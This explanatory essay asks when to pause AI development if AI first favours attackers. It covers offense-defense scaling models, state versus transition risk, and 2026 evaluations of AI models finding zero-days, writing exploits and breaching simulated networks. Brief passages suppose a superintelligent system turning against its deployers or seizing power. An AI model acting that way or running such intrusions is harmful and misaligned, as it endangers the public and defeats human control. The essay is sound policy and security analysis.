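# When to pause AI development if its capabilities help attackers before they help defenders

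## What is the offense-favored window, and what are the options?

Artificial intelligence can help both attackers and defenders. A system that finds software flaws is useful to a criminal trying to break into a hospital's network and to the hospital's engineers trying to fix those flaws first. Some analysts expect attackers to gain while AI systems are moderately capable and defenders to gain once the systems are much stronger. The offense-favored window is the range of AI capability in which progress has helped attackers more than defenders and thereby raised the risk of a catastrophic attack.

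If the offense-favored window exists, pausing AI development just before it would have a very different effect from pausing in the middle of it, which would prolong attackers' advantage. Anyone who proposes a pause for safety therefore has to say when it should start. The answer depends on how the balance between attack and defense changes as AI capabilities grow, which nobody can yet predict with confidence.

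### The offense-defense balance

The concept comes from the study of war. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, names a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the classic work on it. The article is about the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety may make its neighbors less safe. The dilemma's severity depends partly on whether attack or defense is easier. When conquest is easy, even states with no wish to expand have reason to fear each other.

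The offense-defense balance is the ease of attacking compared with the ease of defending. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), Jervis considered both how effective resources used for attack are against resources used for defense and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, kept only the part about resources.

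One common way to measure the offense-defense balance is as a ratio of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. They point out that this definition implicitly assumes the ratio is the same at every scale, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. They instead let the ratio change as both sides invest more. The idea of a window depends on this change, because if the ratio were fixed, an AI system that multiplied both sides' efforts equally could not favor attackers at one level of capability and defenders at another.

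"Offense-favored" is also a relative term. Van Evera says that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when attack is easier than usual. Similarly, attackers in an offense-favored window may still fail most of the time, but they succeed more often than before or need less skill and money to succeed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so there is no single balance for the whole world. For cyber conflict, the political scientist Rebecca Slayton argues that the balance depends on the particular pair of opponents. In ISSF's *AR83 Response*, she summarizes her study of Stuxnet, the computer worm of US and Israeli design that attacked Iranian nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010, and attributes the advantage to how skillfully each adversary manages complex information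 technology and how complex its goals are. On that view, the same AI model could leave a large bank safer from a criminal gang and a small town's water utility more exposed to the same gang.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* gives a reason to expect such splits. Defensive models tend to improve with more training data, so the largest organizations stand to gain the most from automated defense, and security vendors that collect data from many clients are better placed to build it. "The window" is therefore shorthand for several windows, one for each kind of attack, and each may close for some defenders while it is still open for others.

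### The supposed curve

The window can be pictured on a graph with AI capability along the bottom and the risk of catastrophic attack up the side. The line starts low, because weak systems add little to what attackers can already do, but above zero, because people could build terrible weapons before they had AI. It climbs as AI gives attackers abilities that defenders have yet to match, then falls at higher capability if defenders regain the advantage. The range in which they have regained it is the far side of the window.

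Garfinkel and Dafoe, writing for the security magazine War on the Rocks, describe a software version of this pattern: better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first, then help defenders once defenders can find every flaw. Their claim is about the balance between offense and defense, while the graph shows the risk of catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to attack and how much damage one successful attack would do. For example, AI may make fraudulent emails far more convincing and so shift the balance toward attackers in that area, without opening the kind of window that matters for a pause.

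*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper, uses a similar curve to relate the overall level of technology to the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Each level of technology includes both helpful and harmful capabilities, and the height of the curve is the risk that remains after they offset each other. For example, a world in which many people can engineer pathogens may also be able to detect new diseases early and develop vaccines against them. The paper covers more than AI-assisted attacks, but the same reasoning applies to them.

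Three features of the curve are uncertain, and an analyst can be fairly sure of one while knowing little about the others.

One question is at what point AI capabilities start to increase the danger from attackers. The answer depends on particular abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks, and on how much they add to what attackers can already do by other means. It will differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons. It may also become clear only after a developer has built the system in question, which would make it hard to pause just before that point.

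The size of the hump depends on both its height and its width. A low, broad hump can carry the same total risk as a tall, narrow one, but the narrow one is much easier to get past quickly. Width is measured in capability, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of years.

The most disputed question is whether the danger will fall after it rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, writing about technology in general, acknowledge that if progress has raised the danger so far, the hope that the relationship will reverse "may seem naive". They also cite David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted, without a strong defense, that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". They argue that as people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Danger can then rise and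 fall, much as pollution sometimes does. Their economic model shows how a decline could happen, given sensible policy and the right assumptions about preferences, but it is not evidence that defenders will overtake attackers who use AI. If the danger rises and stays high, the offense-favored window never closes, and there is no safer period to reach by moving faster.

### Capability and calendar time

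Harm builds up over time, which the graph does not show. How long people live with each level of capability depends on the speed of development.

The usual tool for combining the window's danger with its length is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assign a hazard rate to each level of technology, multiply it by the time the world spends at that level, and add up the results to get cumulative risk. In this model, faster development shortens the time spent at each level without changing its hazard rate. With a hypothetical hazard rate of 2 percent a year throughout the window, a one-year crossing would carry a risk of about 2 percent, and a five-year crossing a risk of nearly 10 percent.

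By the same sum, if development halts for good at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, an eventual catastrophe is certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because the time spent at that level has no limit. The revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), criticizes other economists on this point because they have tended to study settings in which standing still is perfectly safe, which is not the case if a risky technology already exists.

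That model has an important limit, which the paper acknowledges. The case for speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together, but some protections take a long time regardless of progress in AI. A government needs years to build vaccine factories or replace old hospital computers, however capable the latest AI system is. Where such work matters, the curve itself falls even while capability stands still, and faster development leaves less time for it to fall. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over how large this effect is.

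### State risk and transition risk

The danger inside the window is a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A transition risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "step risk," is a one-off risk from moving into a new condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher Toby Ord also takes up the subject in *The Precipice* (2020).

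A family living in a house with faulty wiring faces a state risk. Each night carries some chance of a fire, so staying twice as long roughly doubles the risk. To leave, they have to drive a loaded van over an icy mountain road. They face that danger only once, however long they wait, and waiting may reduce it if the ice melts. When choosing a date, they have to weigh the added fire risk of staying longer against the chance of a safer drive.

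AI poses both state risks and transition risks. The chance that someone uses an AI system to attack a power grid or design a pathogen is a state risk while the window lasts. The chance that a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) turns against the people who deploy it is mostly a transition risk, and the EA Forum's page lists AI as perhaps the clearest example of that type. Speed affects the two differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the overall chance of death, but stopping for good avoids the remaining pulls. So even if crossing the window quickly reduces the risk from attackers, it doesn't follow that reaching superintelligence quickly is beneficial.

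Ord told the writer Andy Fitch in an interview that he thinks of the precipice as a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey, a narrow ledge to walk along, rather than a cliff that one can and should back away from. He was speaking of all the dangers that began with nuclear weapons. His image fits the offense-favored window only if the window leads to a safer period.

### What a pause means

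The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, which a few developers usually hold. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the frontier to other developers, the public and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A pause is a temporary stop to the growth of frontier capability, during which people keep using existing systems.

During a pause, nobody trains a more capable model, whereas a delayed release only holds back a model that has already been trained. Suppose a company trains a new model, judges it too dangerous to sell, and keeps it in-house for six months. The company's staff can still use it, a spy can try to steal it, and work on the next model can continue. The delay can be worthwhile if the company lets hospitals and software makers use the model in those months. This gives them a defensive head start, a period in which defenders have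 a capability that most attackers still lack.

The distinction also affects where the world is on the curve. Most attackers do not have frontier systems, only those that have spread to them. The best systems could be strong enough to favor defense while attackers use older ones against victims who have bought no protection. A pause stops the frontier from advancing but does not, on its own, stop attackers from getting more capable systems as existing ones spread.

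### The three options

An early halt stops AI development before the window opens and keeps the most dangerous capabilities from being created while it lasts. To work, it needs a usable estimate of where the risk starts to rise and enough cooperation that no developer continues alone. When the halt ends, the window still lies ahead unless defenders have used the time to reduce the peak risk.

Fast crossing means speeding up development to spend less time in the window. It is appealing because state risk accumulates the longer the window lasts. But it depends on attackers' advantage shrinking as capabilities advance, and it brings forward any later transition risk.

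A late pause means continuing development through the offense-favored window and stopping only once defenses have matured. Its supporters accept the danger of the window so that the pause comes when state risk is low and the time can be spent making superintelligence safer. Their plan, too, depends on the window ending and on having some way to tell that it has.

All three aim to avoid a long stop inside the window, when attackers already have the new capabilities and defenders have not caught up. A short stop there might do more good than harm if defenses improved fast enough. During a long stop, the hazard stays at or near its highest level for years.

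Nobody proposes that outcome, but a badly timed pause could produce it. *superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, a critical forum post, quotes a description of a "moratorium strategy" by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who call it "aspirational, but not a viable plan". Under that strategy, AI development would halt either immediately or when testers detect hazardous capabilities such as hacking. An immediate halt could be an early halt, if the window has not yet opened. Waiting for detection is riskier than it looks, because a system that tests well at hacking may already help attackers, and the halt would then begin on the rising part of the curve.

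## Why might AI help attackers first and defenders later?

Garfinkel and Dafoe make the fullest argument for a danger that rises and then falls. They start with ground invasions and the search for software flaws rather than with AI. In these two cases, which they modeled most closely, extra investment by both sides helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender once it was high. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

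### Measuring an attack's success

Their basic tool is a contest success function, a rule that turns the two sides' investments into the success the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the average success S over many attempts. Investment might mean dollars, tanks or hours of work, and success might mean land captured, flaws found or simply victory.

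Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the offense-defense balance from this function. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment the attacker needs to achieve a given result, so a larger number means an easier attack. Success-from-a-ratio is the result the attacker can expect at a given ratio between the two investments, such as one to one. The balance shifts toward offense if either measure rises as the defender invests more, and toward defense if it falls.

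The scale of spending matters because some defenses are worth little until they are complete. Half a wall along a border is nearly worthless, because an army can go around the end. Twice the money buys a whole wall, which is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's successful invasion in 1940 depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

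### Gap exploitation and defensive saturation

Their invasion model works similarly. In their example, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front and needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. At most one unit of troops can be useful at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly.

If the attacker and defender have one unit each, the attacker sends its whole unit to a single point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. By the paper's formula, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 units get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point. That is enough to stop the attack everywhere, because the attacker can send at most one unit to any point.

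Attackers gain at first by concentrating on places the defender has covered thinly (gap exploitation), but these gains decline once the defender has covered everything (defensive saturation).

Software has gaps too. A zero day is a flaw that a program's developers and users don't yet know about. In the model, the attacker gains one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, and "the defender" means everyone with an interest in fixing the software. The attacker's expected haul is:

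E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

S is the number of zero days the attacker acquires, and N is the total number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attacker's and defender's search efforts, measured in units expected to yield one discovery each. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A, because nobody can find more flaws than there are. The rest of the formula is the share of flaws the defender has missed.

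Suppose the software has ten flaws, and each side finds one flaw per unit of effort. With one unit each, the attacker finds one flaw, and the defender has a 90 percent chance of having missed it, so the attacker finds an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. With five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has, on average, missed half of them, so the average rises to 2.5, its highest value. With ten units each, both sides find every flaw, and the average falls to zero.

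The curve changes if the defender puts in only half as much effort as the attacker.

| Attacker's effort | Expected haul if the defender matches it | Expected haul if the defender puts in half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

With slow defenders, the peak haul doubles to 5 and comes at an attacker effort of 10 instead of 5. The haul doesn't return to zero until the attacker's effort reaches 20. Fast defenders, who put in twice the attacker's effort, hold the peak to 1.25, and the haul returns to zero when the attacker's effort reaches 5.

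Ratio-for-success shows the same hump. To expect one zero day, an attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who has put in 1, 2 units against a defender who has put in 5, and 10 units against a defender who has put in 9. The attacker's effort rises at every step, but in the middle of the range it is still small relative to the defender's, who has put in two and a half times as much without preventing the attack. Attackers gain in this range only if they also increase their effort.

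### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions under which attackers are sure to benefit first and defenders later, though this can happen without all four. First, fully covering a point must defeat any attack there, just as a flaw is useless to an attacker once it is fixed. Second, the defender must be able to cover every point if it invests enough. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be likely to find a point where its coverage well exceeds the defender's. Fourth, the whole attack must fail if it fails at every point, and must achieve something if it succeeds at one.

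Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a standard model in which A missiles attack a ship and D interceptors defend it. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets past has a probability Q of hitting the ship:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, and each missile that gets through has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one expected hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten, so more investment on both sides helps the attacker. This would reverse only if the defender could fill the sky with interceptors, but the interceptors would obstruct or destroy one another long before that point. Defensive drones can hover and coordinate, which gives them a better chance of filling the space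 around a target, so Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a reversal plausible with drones but far from certain.

The first condition can fail as well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins. Even a very capable system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The defender can then know exactly what the threat is and still be unable to stop it.

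For software, the weakest assumption is that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. If developers introduce five flaws a month and defenders fix four, the backlog grows however good the search tools are. Garfinkel and Dafoe are therefore optimistic about the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. AI could increase or reduce the number of new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes the work of the security researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend" but also thinks it may help people design software with fewer weaknesses.

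Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, mathematically analyzed a closely related problem, defending an AI system against malicious inputs. If the number of possible attacks is finite, defenders will eventually cover all of them, provided that testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. With ten possible attacks and at least a 10 percent chance of finding each one per round of testing, their formula gives at least a 95 percent chance of covering all ten within 53 rounds.

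The result is weaker when the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because the AI system accepts longer inputs. Defenders still cover each attack eventually, but they may never have covered all of them at once, so a persistent attacker can keep looking for one that still works. The window of danger might then shrink without closing, or not shrink at all, depending on how fast defenders cover attacks compared with how fast new ones become possible.

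### When both sides find the same flaws

The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent. If attacker and defender each find five of ten flaws, they will on average have 2.5 in common, which leaves the attacker with 2.5 that the defender has missed. If similar tools lead both sides to the same five flaws, the attacker knows of none that the defender has missed. Correlated discoveries therefore favor the defender, who can fix the flaws that both sides find.

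Before today's AI tools, there was little overlap in the software flaws that different parties found. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) estimates that more than one party found 12.7 percent of the 2,600-plus flaws it covers, with estimates ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders found, so defenders' searches would barely reduce the supply available to attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low levels of effort, where each side has found only a small part of what there is to find.

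Attackers and defenders using highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than human researchers working in their own ways, which could offset some or all of the attackers' early gains. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) raises the opposite possibility. AI output is partly random, so attackers and defenders who examine the same program may find different flaws, and a defender could spend more on the search and still miss the ones the attacker uses. The size of the attackers' early advantage depends heavily on which possibility is right. It matters less when defenders put in enough effort to find every flaw, since those include any the attackers found.

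### From more investment to more capable AI

Garfinkel and Dafoe connect AI capability to the model's measure of effort by counting effort in discoveries rather than hours. If a new tool lets people find ten times as many flaws in a day, everyone who uses it has in effect invested ten times as much effort.

*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) describes this as a quantitative change, meaning more of an existing kind of force, whereas a qualitative change brings a new kind. The first dreadnought battleship was a qualitative change, and the Anglo-German race to build more of them was a quantitative one. The paper argues that quantitative changes are easier to foresee because nobody has to guess what new tactics will emerge. It also acknowledges that AI's greatest effect might be a qualitative change that nobody has foreseen, which the model would be little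 help in predicting.

Even for quantitative changes, treating more capable AI as more investment by both sides assumes that both have similar access to it. Suppose each side starts with two units of effort in the earlier example of software with ten flaws. If only the defender gets the new tool and its effort rises to ten, the attacker's haul falls steadily from 1.6 to zero, with no hump. If only the attacker gets it, the haul rises from 1.6 to 8 and stays there. Different groups get access to frontier capabilities at different times, so the real path could resemble either case for a while.

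The step also assumes that both sides can use what they find at a similar speed. The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender discovers it, but someone still has to write, test and install a fix. Shostack + Friends' *Vulnerability Finding* charts the results of Project Glasswing, an effort by the AI company Anthropic to find flaws in existing software. The chart starts with 23,019 finds and ends with 88 published advisories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders in critical sectors also find it hard to adopt AI because they need reliable tools and AI lacks standard quality checks, a constraint attackers don't face.

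A delay of a few months in patching prolongs the attackers' advantage, but machines that are never patched may keep it from ending. Suppose both sides find all ten flaws in some software, but defenders fix only five because the others are in old machines that nobody can update. The attacker then has five usable flaws, and further progress in finding flaws doesn't change that. A defender who fixes every flaw they find but puts in half the effort would leave the same number of usable flaws until the attacker had found all ten. After that, this defender would eventually find and fix the rest, while the five flaws in the old machines would remain usable.

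It is also unclear which side AI will speed up more. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who has to get through several defenses before being detected. In this model, the chance of at least one breach is sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides. AI can do little to speed up some attack steps, because software already automates network scans and a deceptive email works only when a person reads it. Defenders can also deliberately slow attacks down, for instance by requiring a human to approve risky actions.

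### Has the balance ever shifted this much?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the useful question is whether and how AI will shift the balance, regardless of which side has the advantage now. Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that the shift will be large. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, he points out that the rate of death in war shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing and gene sequencing have become vastly cheaper, yet neither cyberattacks nor biological attacks have overwhelmed the world. He suggests this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold what it has conquered, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that favors attack or defense may do little to change who wins.

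A reply titled *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* disputes the use of war deaths as a measure. Deaths can be high when defense has the advantage, because wars then drag on, as the First World War did. The graph's logarithmic scale also makes very large swings look small. The worst wars have also become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but conflicts that deadly have occurred several times a century since. A commenter on the reply suggests another explanation for this trend, that modern wars involve more of the planet at once.

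Losses can also stay level because people take more risks as defenses improve. Banks put accounts online only once encryption made it reasonably safe. The rate of online theft may therefore stay steady even when defenses improve greatly, because there is also more online to steal.

The more important reply for the window is that a temporary advantage can be enough to do lasting harm. Stronger neighbors have destroyed or absorbed many societies, and a later recovery in the balance did not help them. The reply mainly concerns an AI system that seizes power from humans, but the point applies to human attackers too. A three-year window would barely show on a six-century graph, but one successful attack with an engineered pathogen in that time could kill millions of people.

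Tabarrok's evidence counts most against the idea that AI will give attackers a large and permanent advantage. It is weaker evidence against a brief rise in that advantage, which is what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model produces. His explanation also fits states better than small groups whose members are willing to die, because a state that releases a pathogen has a population to protect from it.

### Rival states

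States have a separate reason to worry about the middle of the range. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In their model, the states' welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, somewhat above its lowest point when offense has a strong advantage, and lowest in between.

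When defense has a strong advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, and states can spend the rest of their resources on other things. As attacking becomes easier, each state has to spend more to deter the other. War is most wasteful when neither attack nor defense has much of an advantage. An extra division then affects the outcome most, so both sides build as many as they can, and battles tend to end in stalemate and lead to more battles. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. One example is Japan's century of civil war, which ended when new weapons and organization made it possible to conquer and hold large areas.

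*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) urges caution about that last part of the curve. Leaders have often started wars that they expected to win quickly but that lasted years, and peace under strong defensive advantage remains the best outcome in the model. The balance may also matter less when war is extremely destructive. If even a certain victory would leave the attacker worse off than peace, as it might between states whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike, neither side gains by attacking. The October version of the paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

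The model gives both states the same resources and a single shared balance between attack and defense. An essay on the blog The Course Correct points out that real rivals have two balances, one for each direction of attack. In its example, the first country must spend three times as much to attack as the second spends to defend, and six times as much to defend as the second spends to attack. Attack is then the better use of money for both countries, even the first, which would have to outspend its rival by more to defend than to attack.

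The "intermediate" zone in Bressler and colleagues' paper is a moderate offensive advantage, which need not coincide with a moderate level of AI capability. If the advantage AI gives attackers peaks at a high level, states would pass through the zone twice, once as the advantage grows and once as it shrinks. If it peaks at a moderate level, the peak is the worst point. In either case, a pause that held two rival states in the zone would prolong heavy spending on arms and leave them exposed for longer to the most destructive kind of war.

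## Does this pattern hold for cyberattacks and for bioweapons?

Software comes close to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions for a danger that rises and then falls, not least because a vendor can copy a fix to millions of machines for almost nothing. Biology fits those conditions less well, because even a defender who understands a pathogen perfectly has to make and administer a vaccine dose for each person. The danger therefore probably follows a different course in each domain, and a pause timed for one could begin at the wrong point for the other.

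Public evidence about AI and cyberattacks accumulated during 2026, but there is much less about AI and bioweapons, partly because nobody can safely test a pathogen the way a security researcher tests a break-in.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested it. Testers gave the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked it to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

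The model found zero days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw lets an attacker crash machines over a network. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, but writing an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to break in, mostly helps attackers. The jump in capability was larger for exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in one version of Firefox and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, including the sandbox that contains the damage from a break-in, so these were not 181 ways into a real user's computer. But the skill needed to write an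 exploit had fallen sharply. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take control of a remote machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at patching. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anyone hoping to pause development just before the dangerous capability arrived would have had very little warning.

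More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published these results, but most had not yet been reported to anyone who could fix them. Human experts check each serious report before Anthropic passes it on. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed is more informative, and it was also low. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes the company's count for flaws of every severity on that date, which was 97 patched out of 1,596.

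The share of findings that had been fixed had not improved much by the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings nearly five months into the project. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, could not reconcile the two. By either count, more than 98 percent of the findings remained unfixed. Only about a tenth had reached a maintainer.

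Soon after the announcement, Schneier and Lie (2026) complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had published its successes without its rate of false alarms. The company later reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and found 90.6 percent valid. The ledger is consistent with that rate, since its 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries make up 9 percent of the total, about what a 91 percent rate would produce. Garrity doubts the rate because those entries outnumber the fixed ones, but fixes take months. His objection to the model's severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that both had rated, the model called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3 percent high or critical.

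Other critics deny that Mythos Preview was special. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is no better than other models at finding flaws, and he and Lie point out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions a similar objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If these critics are right, there is more reason to worry, because attackers can use public models too.

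### Anthropic's forecast and the fuzzer precedent

Carlini and colleagues predict something close to the curve in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. They think attackers could gain the advantage in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models", and they expect a turbulent transition even if labs are careful. In the long term they expect defenders to gain more, because developers will be able to fix flaws before new code ships. That would address the model's weakest assumption, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest.

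One precedent in cybersecurity is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. When fuzzers were first used at large scale, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. Fuzzers are now a routine part of defense, and a project called OSS-Fuzz runs them on important open-source software.

This is one case, cited by a company with a commercial interest in the conclusion. It also differs importantly from the present one, because a fuzzer finds a crash that a skilled person then has to turn into a break-in, while Mythos Preview can do both.

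The fuzzer's history also fits a less reassuring interpretation, in which software has a series of humps, one for each large improvement in tools, and the far side of each lasts only until the next improvement. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. Defenders had nearly exhausted the flaws that fuzzers can find, and then a better tool exposed more.

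### The UK's cyber ranges

Anthropic was testing its own product, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models from several companies on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first looking around a corporate network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment.

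Neither range had anyone defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

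| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

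The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's testers had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows's own protections, and no security staff were watching the network. A setup mistake also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems than the testers had intended, though still no passwords, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result therefore shows what these models can do once they have a foothold, but not how often they could get one.

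Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he also thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

These ranges measure only how well models attack. The network stays as it was built, whereas a real company could have used the same model to find and close routes into its systems beforehand. So the table is good evidence that attackers' abilities are rising fast, but it can't show whether defenders with equal access would have kept up.

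### Which defensive work AI speeds up

Several of Anthropic's partners say AI has increased the rate at which they find software flaws more than tenfold. AI also helps people check a report, reproduce the problem and draft a fix. People who find flaws in their own code can fix them quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says its customers used a different model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks.

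Open-source software is slower to patch because it often depends on volunteers. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports less often. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security vendor Tuskira, which estimates that roughly 25 verified flaws come in each day and one and a half credited repairs go out. The repair figure is probably too low, since some maintainers release fixes without announcing them.

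Installing the fix then takes more time, because a company that applies a patch without testing it may break its own systems. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software and longer for embedded or regulated equipment. Tuskira estimates three to five months from the private report of a flaw to a working fix inside a company. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours. But *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, which suggest that hurried patching is itself breaking systems.

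AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By these two estimates, the length of tasks that attackers' tools can complete could roughly double in the time it takes to put a single fix in place.

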